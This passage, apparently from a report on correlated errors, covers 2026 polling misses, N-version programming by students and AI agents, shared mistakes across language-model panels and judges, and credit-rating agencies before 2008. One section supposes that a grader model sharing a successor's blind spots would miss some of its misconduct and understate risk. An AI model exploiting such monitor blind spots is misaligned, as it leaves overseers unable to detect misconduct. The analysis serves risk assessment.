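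In the November 2026 midterms, the polls missed in the opposite direction. With more than 116 million votes counted, Democrats led the national House vote by 13.5 points, the largest margin for either party since 1974 (Political Wire, *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote*, 2026). The final polling average from the forecasting site Silver Bulletin had them ahead by 8.9 (Neal Rothschild, *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, 2026). In *Where America's pollsters got the mid-terms wrong*, Kellner (2026) points out that chance could almost explain such a gap in a single poll, but not in an average of more than twenty. If the polls had been twenty independent random samples of 800 people, a miss of 4.6 points would be about six standard errors.

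Polling errors in state races also tended to run in the same direction. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points across House, Senate and governor races and the national House vote. The typical miss since 1998, in either direction, was 2.8 points. Democrats did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. If the direction of each miss were a separate coin toss, Democrats would beat their polls in at least 18 of the 22 races about once in 460 elections.

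The polls still pointed to the right winner in most places. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, concluded that they captured the direction of the election but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. A shared error makes polls pick the wrong winner only where it is larger than the margin of victory. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* that the polling average had the Republican ahead in the Texas governor's race and the South Carolina Senate race, but Democrats won both.

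### A bias to subtract, or noise nobody can predict

By 2024, the polls had overstated support for the Democrats in three presidential elections in a row. If this were a lasting bias, analysts could correct for it, as the British Treasury does for optimism in cost estimates. But three misses in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, and Pasek and colleagues note that presidential polls since the 1930s have underestimated each party about equally often.

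The seven national misses in the table average +0.3 points, with a standard error of 1.0, so there is no sign of a lasting lean. Subtracting the previous election's miss from each presidential average since 2004 would have raised the typical error from 2.3 points to 3.1. This correction would have helped in 2020 and 2024, when people were most likely to start trusting it. Subtracting 2024's average lean of 2.7 points from the 2026 House average would then have produced a forecast Democratic lead of 6.2 points and increased the miss from 4.6 points to 7.3.

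The polls may have a stable bias, but only when Trump is on the ballot. All three overstatements came in years when he was, and the misses in the 2018 and 2022 midterms were small, at +0.1 and −0.6 points across all offices. Three elections with one candidate aren't enough to settle this, and a bias that depends on the candidate would help little in predicting later elections.

Pollsters' efforts to fix the earlier misses may have contributed to the new one. Rothschild cites a Pew analysis which found that pollsters weighted nearly 70% of national polls in 2024 by party or past vote, largely to avoid missing Republicans again. But Morris's data suggest that the weighting was not the main problem. Morris's final poll, weighted to match the 2024 result, still had Democrats ahead by 12 points, close to the outcome. In Morris's September and October polls, people who said they would definitely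 vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points. Morris mainly blames firms' models of who was likely to vote, especially those that relied most on whether people had voted before. Kellner attributes about half of the miss to young voters, who moved towards the Democrats more than any other age group.

After the November 2025 elections, RealClearPolling's *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* (2025) warned that samples that had worked in 2024 would not work in the midterms. In September 2026, Morris wrote that the polls might be underestimating Democrats, in reply to people who expected the polls to underestimate Republicans again. Both views were plausible before the votes were counted.

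### Wider intervals

Forecasters can't predict the direction of the common error, so they allow for its size. *Variance Deltas for Visualizing and Explaining Posterior Uncertainty* (2026) describes a model of the 2016 presidential polls that does this. The model has separate terms for several sources of polling error, including the difference between polls of registered voters and polls of likely voters. It also allows support to be correlated across states, so a surprise in one state makes similar surprises in others more likely.

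Polls for the 2026 House vote averaged 8.9 points, and the result was 13.5. A forecaster who treated the polls as twenty independent samples of 800 people would have put a 95% interval of 7.4 to 10.4 points around the average, and the result was far outside it. National presidential polls since 2000 have typically missed by 2.5 points, and an interval based on that figure runs from 4.1 to 13.7, which just includes the result. Allowing for shared error in this way avoids false confidence, but the best guess is still 8.9 and the interval is almost ten points wide.

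The record of published forecasts is mixed. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues cite the *New York Times* forecast from the day before the 2016 election, which gave Hillary Clinton an 85% chance of winning. Trump beat the forecasts by only about 2 points, but in nearly all the key states at once. In 2020, *The Economist* expected Biden to win between 259 and 415 electoral votes. He won 306, which was well inside that range despite the worst polling miss in 40 years.

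In 2026, forecasters and betting markets gave Democrats an 84% to 98% chance of winning the House and a roughly 50% to 82% chance of winning the Senate, according to Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*. Democrats won both. Morris ranks the forecasters by Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Morris's own model, FiftyPlusOne, gave the 98% and came first on the House, but a forecaster who ignored shared error and said 100% would have scored better. A single result can't show whether a forecaster allowed for the right amount of uncertainty, and the hundreds of seats decided that night aren't independent tests because they share one polling error.

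### What the measurement needed

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues write that separating bias from variance takes many surveys and many outcomes, "not merely a large number of respondents". It also requires knowing the correct answer, which is never available for most surveys. Their study covered 608 elections with official results.

Those elections provided plenty of data for measuring how large the shared error in a state race tends to be. They provide much less evidence on whether polls favour one party in the long run, because nearly all of them fell in nine national election years, and polls of races in the same year tend to miss in the same direction. *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls* (Selb, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapted the model to 5,240 German national polls going back to 1994. Germany elects its parliament about every four years, so those polls could be checked against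 fewer than ten results.

If the common error in national US polls is typically 2.5 points, it would take four elections for a lasting lean of 2.5 points to reach twice its standard error. A lean of one point would take 25 elections, or a century of presidential races. Forecasting panels on AI catastrophe have few resolved questions, so a lasting lean in their estimates would be much harder to detect. Pollsters also have a strong reason to find and fix a lean, since everyone sees their mistakes within days. Developers rarely get such feedback on catastrophic risks.

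## Separately built programs and AI models that make the same mistakes

Polling firms make similar errors partly because they use similar methods on the same hard-to-reach public. An obvious remedy is to have estimators work separately, each choosing their own method without seeing the others' work. Software engineers tested this in the 1980s, and researchers have recently repeated the test with AI models.

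### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is a way to protect a system from faults in its software. Several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating. All the versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority output. If reliable versions fail independently, two of them will almost never fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986, which they describe in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass tests on 200 inputs before running on a million more, drawn to resemble real use. Six versions never failed, and the average version failed on only about 700 of the million inputs.

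The 1986 paper counted 1,255 inputs on which at least two versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at the same average rate, there would have been fewer than 200 such inputs. All the correlated failures involved versions from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart, so copying between classmates can't explain them.

Majority voting among three versions still cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18, to about 40 inputs in a million. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have cut it by a factor of more than 400. An engineer who assumed independence would have been right to use three versions but would have greatly overestimated their safety.

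The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, blamed a "casual programming process". He and his former students also objected that the program was small and the 200-input screening too short. They pointed to UCLA projects with stricter methods, in which different versions rarely had identical faults.

Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. Many of the coincident failures in their experiment came from different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, that happened to cause failures on the same inputs. The UCLA papers had not reported any test of whether failures were independent.

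Better evidence came from *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a paper from a NASA-led project. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on 921,000 inputs. Knight and Leveson report that the researchers, who included one of their critics, also found that the versions did not fail independently. Majority voting among three versions failed about a thirtieth as often as a single version.

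### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how programmers who never meet can fail together. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a given input. On that input, two teams' failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, and

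average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If two separately written programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of their average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in difficulty across inputs. Since that variance can't be negative, the programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and more often unless every input is equally hard.

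Suppose one input in 1,000 is tricky. A fifth of all teams get the tricky inputs wrong, and every team gets the rest right. Each program fails on 0.02% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.004%, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A majority of three gets about 10% of the tricky inputs wrong, so voting only halves the failure rate. If 60% of teams got the tricky inputs wrong, a majority of three would fail on 65% of them, and adding teams would raise the failure rate further.

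The theory suggests varying the method rather than adding teams. Littlewood and Miller extended it to teams that use different methods, each with its own θ. The variance in the formula then becomes the covariance between the two methods' difficulties. This is smaller if different inputs are difficult for each method, and it can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

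When developers judge the same proposed step, the question is their shared input, and a tricky question has the same effect as misleading evidence in the jury example.

### Programs written by AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and AI systems in place of students. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the screening. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

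A vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 68% never failed. The others failed on more than 400 inputs on average, slightly more than a typical single program. Voting removed mistakes that only one member of a trio made, but not those caused by a bug that two members shared.

The gains look smaller on a broader set of tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. A vote among five solutions raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the solutions had failed independently. When one model wrote all the solutions, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming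 language or prompt.

### When two models choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests make shared mistakes easy to see, because two models that both fail can still choose different wrong options. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models chose the same wrong option. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

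The formula for the effective number of estimates requires an error correlation, so it does not apply directly to agreement among wrong answers. The HELM figure could mean that two models share a reason for 40% of their joint errors and guess at random on the rest.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared characteristic raises agreement when models are wrong, holding the others fixed. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. Higher accuracy also raised agreement, and on HELM it had a larger effect than a shared developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often when wrong, while a shared developer added only 2 points.

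Eckhardt and Lee's explanation probably applies here. As models improve, they stop making careless mistakes, and their remaining errors are concentrated on questions with a tempting wrong answer. But some of the effect may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two excellent models will both be marked wrong on a question whose official answer is wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to estimating a risk because the answers are numbers. They compared the ratings with a human's and found that the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. At that correlation, no number of models is worth more than about 1.5 independent ones. The correlation is probably overstated, because any mistake in the human rating counts as an error for every model.

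In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) show that shared mistakes can limit the accuracy of a majority vote. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. Their majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

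The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to voting, because nobody could be sure which model was best before marking the answers. The average model scored only 74.6%, so the vote beat a randomly chosen model by almost ten points. But fifteen independent models of average accuracy would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time. Three would have done so about 84% of the time, so the fifteen models did about as well as three independent ones.

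Some of the hardest questions show how separate models come to share an error. Two required a government resolution that the researchers had not given to any of the models. Another concerned a court ruling issued after the models' training data ended. One was faulty, with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

### How many votes a panel contains

Developers and researchers often use AI models to judge other models' answers, and some use panels of several judges to reduce the effect of individual quirks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much a panel adds. Nine models from seven companies classified 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer.

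The nine AI judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Five judges provided 90% of that, and adding more similar judges could not raise the figure above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

Unanimity was also weak evidence that the judges were right. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or statistically inferring each one's reliability, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

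Kohli checked whether the models were failing on questions that people also find hard. Differences in how much the human annotators disagreed explained only 7% of the gap on the main set of questions. Most of the difficulties the models shared were not ones that people had, so a human reviewer would struggle to guess which unanimous verdicts to distrust. But the answer key is a majority opinion about language, so some shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators didn't choose.

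### When every model is wrong

A theoretical result explains why adding models stops helping. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, treat each model's performance on a true-or-false question as a hidden score

*Z* = √ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) ξ

*U* is how easy the question is for all the models, ξ is the individual model's luck, and both are standard normal. A model is wrong if its score falls below a threshold τ, which depends on its accuracy. With unlimited models, individual luck averages out, and most models are wrong whenever √ρ *U* is below τ. The probability of this is Φ(τ/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

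For models that are right 80% of the time, τ is −0.84. If ρ is 0.5, even combining an unlimited number of them will give a wrong answer about 12% of the time. Averaging the hidden scores of two independent models would give the same error rate, which matches the limit of 1/ρ derived earlier for averages of risk estimates.

Real models fail together even more often than this kind of theory predicts. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the total, while a statistical model like Turkmen's, fitted to the same data, predicted 2.1%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

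A vote cannot produce an answer that none of the voters gave, so it fails whenever every model is wrong. Chen proved that the correlations between pairs of models cannot reveal how often this happens. For example, three models can each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, and still differ in how often all three are wrong together. If the three are independent, they are all wrong one time in eight. If the number of wrong models is always odd, they are all wrong one time in four, and if it is always even, they are never all wrong.

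The effective number of estimates is calculated from pairwise correlations, so it can make a panel look safer than it is. Suppose all models fail together on 5% of questions and each errs independently on 20% of the rest. The correlation between any two is only 0.17, which implies a limit of six effective estimates, but the chance that all of them are wrong will never fall below 5%, however many models are added.

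The table applies the effective-number formula to the measured error correlations.

| Task | Models | Error correlation | Effective number | Limit with unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating résumés (Kim and colleagues) | 20 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mathematics problems (Chen) | 67 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Choosing the better of two answers (Kohli) | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Classifying sentence pairs (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
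| Competitive programming (Chen) | 18 | 0.27 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Multiple-choice science (Chen) | 52 | 0.25 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The science questions give the most encouraging result, but Chen found that this was partly due to their format. For each multiple-choice question, at least one model was right. When the models had to write their own answers to 79 of the same questions, they all failed on the same 10. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to pick the right option by luck. The same caution applies to the Colombian benchmark, where at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. A risk estimate is more like a written answer, because developers don't choose from a short list that contains the true probability.

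### What choosing dissimilar models gains

Mixed panels help in some settings. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the single best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 across the different models and 0.80 across repeated answers from the single model. The mixed panel was more accurate by 2.7 points on average and did better in all 60 splits of the data. On the mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

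The similar accuracy was important. When Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of varying quality, a majority vote scored an average of 10 points below the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones. Diverse but weaker models often outvoted a strong one.

Turkmen and colleagues proved that if models made independent errors, the best panel would contain the most accurate ones. For models with correlated errors, they built the panel one model at a time, adding whichever contributed the most new information to those already chosen. For the same number of models, this method beat picking the most accurate ones on medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews. But it requires questions with known answers to estimate the correlations.

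Choosing models from different companies is a crude way to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the effective number of independent models from 2.18 to 1.93. Kohli calculated that halving the average correlation would raise the effective number to about 3.5, but none of the tested changes came close to doing so.

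People seem to provide more variety than models. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the same questions. The estimate came from simulated panels, and the annotators' own majority defined the right answer, so the comparison somewhat favours people. The result is still a reason to include human assessors on a panel of models.

### When one model checks another

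Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the kind of mistake that matters most when one model checks another, which is when both accept a false claim. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both will accept the same 9.8% of false claims, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore reduce shared errors more than a modest gain in diversity.

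Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which raises the effective number of independent models in a pair only from 1.47 to 1.59. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

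They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked each model separately about two opposite claims, exactly one of which had to be true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they have certainly shared an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the mistake. Similarly, developers might notice if their probabilities for "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" added up to more than 100%, but a consistent set of estimates can still be far too optimistic.

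These findings matter for developers' risk estimates because developers use AI models to help evaluate AI models, and Anthropic has had Claude review one of its risk reports. Suppose AI graders cause half the variance of the noise in each developer's estimate, and the other half is independent. If all five developers use the same grader, their estimates have an error correlation of 0.5 and are as informative as 1.67 independent ones, as in the earlier worked example. If they use different graders whose errors are correlated at 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, the five estimates are as informative as 2.8 independent ones.

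The graders' mistakes may also have a consistent direction. Kim and colleagues tested replacing the answer key with a judge model's own answers. The judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. If a developer's existing model graded a more capable successor this way on a test of dangerous knowledge, the successor would look less capable than it was. If a grader searched the successor's work for misconduct but tended to overlook the same things as the successor, it would miss some of that misconduct. In both cases, the estimated risk would be too low.

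If every developer relied on graders with these faults, they would all tend to underestimate risk, even if nobody at any of the companies wanted a low number. False alarms could offset some of this error, and expert-written answer keys would keep the graders from underrating stronger models. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers. Developers can do this by having people grade a random sample of the same work.

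## Credit-rating agencies paid by the issuers they rated

Unlike pollsters and programmers, credit-rating agencies sometimes have a reason to prefer errors in one direction. Before the 2008 financial crisis, two or three agencies often judged the risk of the same mortgage security, and each earned far more if the deal went ahead with its rating attached.

### How mortgage securities got their ratings

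A credit rating is a grade for how likely a debt is to be repaid, from AAA at the top through AA, A and BBB to riskier grades. One step, such as AAA to AA+, is called a notch, and ratings below BBB− are below investment grade. John Moody published the first bond ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors in manuals, according to the Mercatus Center. By the 2000s, the three main agencies (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch) were charging the issuers, the companies that sold the debt.

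To create a mortgage security, a bank pooled many mortgages and divided the pool's income into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the highest lost money only after every tranche below it was wiped out. This let banks sell most of a pool of risky loans as AAA, typically 70% to 85% (Benmelech and Dlugosz, *The Credit Rating Crisis*, 2010). A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeated the process with tranches of other securities in place of loans. Moody's alone rated 45,000 mortgage securities AAA between 2000 and 2007 (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, *FCIC Press Conference Transcript*, 2011). In 2006 it gave that rating to about 30 of them every working day.

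Banks had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. A bank that disliked an agency's answer could pay a small fee to end the contract, keep the answer secret and go to a competitor. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) quotes Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager who once refused a questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and "received the two AAA ratings he was looking for".

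Issuers usually bought two ratings because investors accepted lower yields in return for the reassurance. Griffin and colleagues estimate that the yield on a CDO's AAA tranches was about 0.04 percentage points lower if both Moody's and Standard & Poor's had rated the CDO. This saved the issuer about $1.5 million on an average deal, three times the typical rating fee.

The reassurance proved unreliable. The economist Lawrence White noted in 2010 that, of the CDO tranches issued from 2005 to 2007 that Standard & Poor's had originally rated AAA, 90% had lost that rating by June 2009 and 80% had fallen below investment grade. Among all securities of this general type that Moody's rated, Benmelech and Dlugosz found that the average downgrade was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. The average downgrade for corporate bonds in the 2001–2 recession was only 1.8 notches.

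### What a second and third rating added

If each agency had contributed independent information, securities with more ratings should have kept their original ratings more often. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested this on 30,499 tranches that banks had packaged into 534 CDOs. The table shows how many tranches had lost their original rating by January 2008.

| Agencies that rated the tranche | Tranches | Share downgraded |
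|---|---|---|
| One | 1,858 | 12.8% |
| Two | 17,927 | 16.2% |
| Three | 8,187 | 21.8% |

In the raw figures, tranches with more ratings were downgraded more often, possibly because issuers sought more ratings for more complicated securities. When Benmelech and Dlugosz compared tranches of the same type and age, those with one rating were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three, while those with two were no more likely to be downgraded than those with three. Among AAA tranches, the added downgrade risk associated with a single rating was 13.8 points in one version of the analysis, but smaller and not statistically significant in another. AAA tranches with three ratings were 1.4 points less likely to be downgraded than those with two, a statistically significant difference.

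Griffin and colleagues found the opposite for CDOs themselves. They followed 2,790 CDOs with $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches until June 2010, when far more of the losses had appeared. CDOs rated by only one of the two largest agencies had about a third of the odds of breaking their own terms and entering an "event of default" that CDOs rated by both had. This held even after they controlled for the yield investors initially demanded.

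The two studies covered different securities over different periods, and single-rated deals were a small and possibly unusual group in both. Even so, Benmelech and Dlugosz found only a small gain from a third rating, and only among AAA tranches, while in Griffin and colleagues' data even a second rating did not indicate lower risk.

The agencies' ratings had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with one another in Benmelech and Dlugosz's data. These figures can't be used to calculate an effective number of estimates, because that depends on the correlation between the agencies' errors. The downgrades are better evidence that the agencies made the same mistakes.

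### An error that honest agencies could share

Part of the shared error came from how the agencies modelled defaults. Their models differed in detail, but all had to assume how likely mortgages were to default together, and the safety of a top tranche depends heavily on that likelihood.

Take a pool of 100 equal mortgages, each with a 5% chance of defaulting and losing its full value. The top tranche loses money only if more than 15 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of this is about 1 in 27,000. Now suppose national house prices have a one in ten chance of falling, and each mortgage has a 23% chance of default if they fall and a 3% chance if they don't. The average chance of default is still 5%, and the correlation between any two defaults is only 0.08, but the chance that the top tranche loses money is now almost 10%.

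An analyst who overlooked the link to national house prices would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 2,600. Other analysts who overlooked it would make the same error, so a second or third rating from them would not correct it.

Benmelech and Dlugosz conclude that the rating models did not properly account for how house prices move together across the country. The agencies had little history to learn this from, because banks had sold mortgage securities only since 1977 and national house prices had not fallen sharply in that time. From 1992 to 2001, the agencies changed few ratings each year, and upgrades and downgrades were roughly in balance, so anyone checking that record for bias would have found almost none.

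The number of securities made the record look more informative than it was, because thousands of ratings depended on one forecast of the national housing market. In the average CDO that Benmelech and Dlugosz studied, about 70% of the assets depended directly on housing, and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs also concentrated in housing. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006.

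This error fits the definition of correlated noise, because the same methods might have made an agency too cautious before a long housing boom. But one national collapse can't show whether such errors average out over time.

### How fees turned disagreement into optimism

The agencies' fees could make ratings too high in two ways. One is rating shopping, in which issuers ask several agencies for ratings and publish only the best, so the published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. The table shows how many notches above the truth the published rating would be, on average, if there were three unbiased agencies whose errors each had a standard deviation of one notch.

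| What the issuer publishes | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating of one agency picked at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The highest of three ratings | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0 |
| The highest two of three, averaged | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0 |

Ratings shopping, like the unilateralist's curse, has the least effect when errors are most alike. It would also do little harm if investors knew which agencies the issuer had asked, because they could allow for the missing ratings.

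An agency can also raise its own rating to avoid losing an issuer's business, which Griffin and colleagues call rating catering. Disclosing which agencies the issuer had asked would not correct this, because the ratings themselves are too high.

In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009), Griffin and Tang compared Standard & Poor's ratings of 916 CDOs with the output of the agency's own model. On average, the share of a CDO that the agency rated AAA was 12.1 percentage points larger than its model supported. The agency adjusted this share upwards for 84% of the CDOs. For the fifth of CDOs with the weakest results, the model supported a AAA rating for 42.6% of the deal, and the agency added another 26.8 percentage points.

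An analyst may have good reasons to adjust a model's result, such as an unusually experienced manager or insurance against losses. Griffin and Tang found that such features didn't explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also suffered worse downgrades later, which is hard to explain if the analysts were adding sound information that the model lacked. In the published version (2012), Griffin and Tang add that the adjustments supported increasingly large AAA tranches.

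Griffin, Nickerson and Tang compared the assumptions that Moody's and Standard & Poor's each made about the same 716 CDOs. The assumed default probabilities differed by 30% on average and the assumed default correlations by 57%. Yet among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96% by value.

The agencies reached this agreement partly by moving towards the more lenient view. When Moody's model supported more AAA debt than Standard & Poor's model did, Standard & Poor's adjusted upward by about 70% of the gap. In the reverse case, Moody's adjusted upward by about 35% of the gap. Griffin and colleagues caution that these figures only approximate how the agencies influenced each other. When the losses came, Standard & Poor's downgraded a CDO more than Moody's did if it had originally judged the assets to be riskier than Moody's had, which suggests that its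 first assessment contained useful information.

The fees therefore added optimism to each estimate and also gave the stricter agency a reason to discard the information that made its opinion worth having. An investor who averaged the two models' results would have had a more cautious estimate than one who averaged the two published ratings.

### What happened when the payer changed

Mortgage ratings alone can't show how much of the optimism came from payment, because issuers paid all three agencies. The 1970s provide a better test, because Moody's began charging issuers for bond ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after July 1974.

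When two agencies rate the same bond, subtracting one rating from the other removes the bond's true quality and any error the agencies share. The difference between their biases remains, along with each agency's own noise, which averages out over many bonds. If the average difference in ratings changes when Standard & Poor's starts charging issuers, and no other change affects only one agency, the new fees are the likely cause.

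Before the switch, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. Afterwards, Standard & Poor's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. In a 2011 summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. The rise reduced a bond's yield by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

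This is good evidence that payment affects estimates. It measures only the bias that changed with the payer, so it leaves out any optimism Standard & Poor's already had in 1973.

The higher ratings could also have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* argues that contracts with issuers gave agencies more access to private information, and finds that ratings predicted default better after the agencies switched to issuer-pay. Weaker companies may have had the most good news to share privately, which could explain some of the pattern Jiang and colleagues found.

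Both findings could be true, because better information could have made the ratings less noisy while the fees added bias. An agency can become better at ranking bonds by risk while rating all of them slightly too high. If a decision depends on whether a risk is below a fixed limit, the added bias could outweigh the improvement in ranking.

Griffin and colleagues cite research by Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia that found ratings from Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, to be better than those that issuers bought. They also cite two studies of new competitors. Becker and Milbourn found that competition from Fitch, which issuers pay, lowered the quality of Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of corporate bonds, while Xia found that competition from Egan-Jones improved Standard & Poor's ratings. In these two studies, the effect of adding an estimator depended on whether it had the same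 stake as the existing ones.

Borrowers' behaviour also suggests that bond buyers are wary of issuer-paid ratings. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* found that some firms borrow from banks or similar lenders instead of selling bonds when their issuer-paid rating is higher than their investor-paid one.

Some investors might also have wanted generous ratings. Rules often limited banks, insurers and pension funds to highly rated debt, so a generous rating could let them buy a risky bond for its higher yield. The gap between the ratings of issuer-paid and investor-paid agencies therefore shows only how much their biases differ.

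### The defence of honest error

The agencies' main defence was that almost everyone made the same mistake. Deven Sharma, the president of Standard & Poor's, told Congress in October 2008 that virtually nobody, including homeowners, regulators and investors, had anticipated what was happening. The banks' losses support this. Citigroup wrote off $34 billion on CDOs of this kind and Merrill Lynch $26 billion, money they would hardly have risked if they had known the ratings were wrong.

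Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers inflate ratings by shopping among agencies, but argues that removing the agencies' incentive to inflate them would not make ratings accurate. Lucas tests this on the period from July 2007 to June 2009, when Standard & Poor's had no commercial reason to inflate its ratings of subprime securities (those backed by loans to riskier borrowers) but still failed to rate them accurately. This is a useful test of whether honest agencies can be badly wrong, but a weaker test of what caused the original ratings, because an agency may be slow to admit an old mistake even after it has stopped earning money from new deals.

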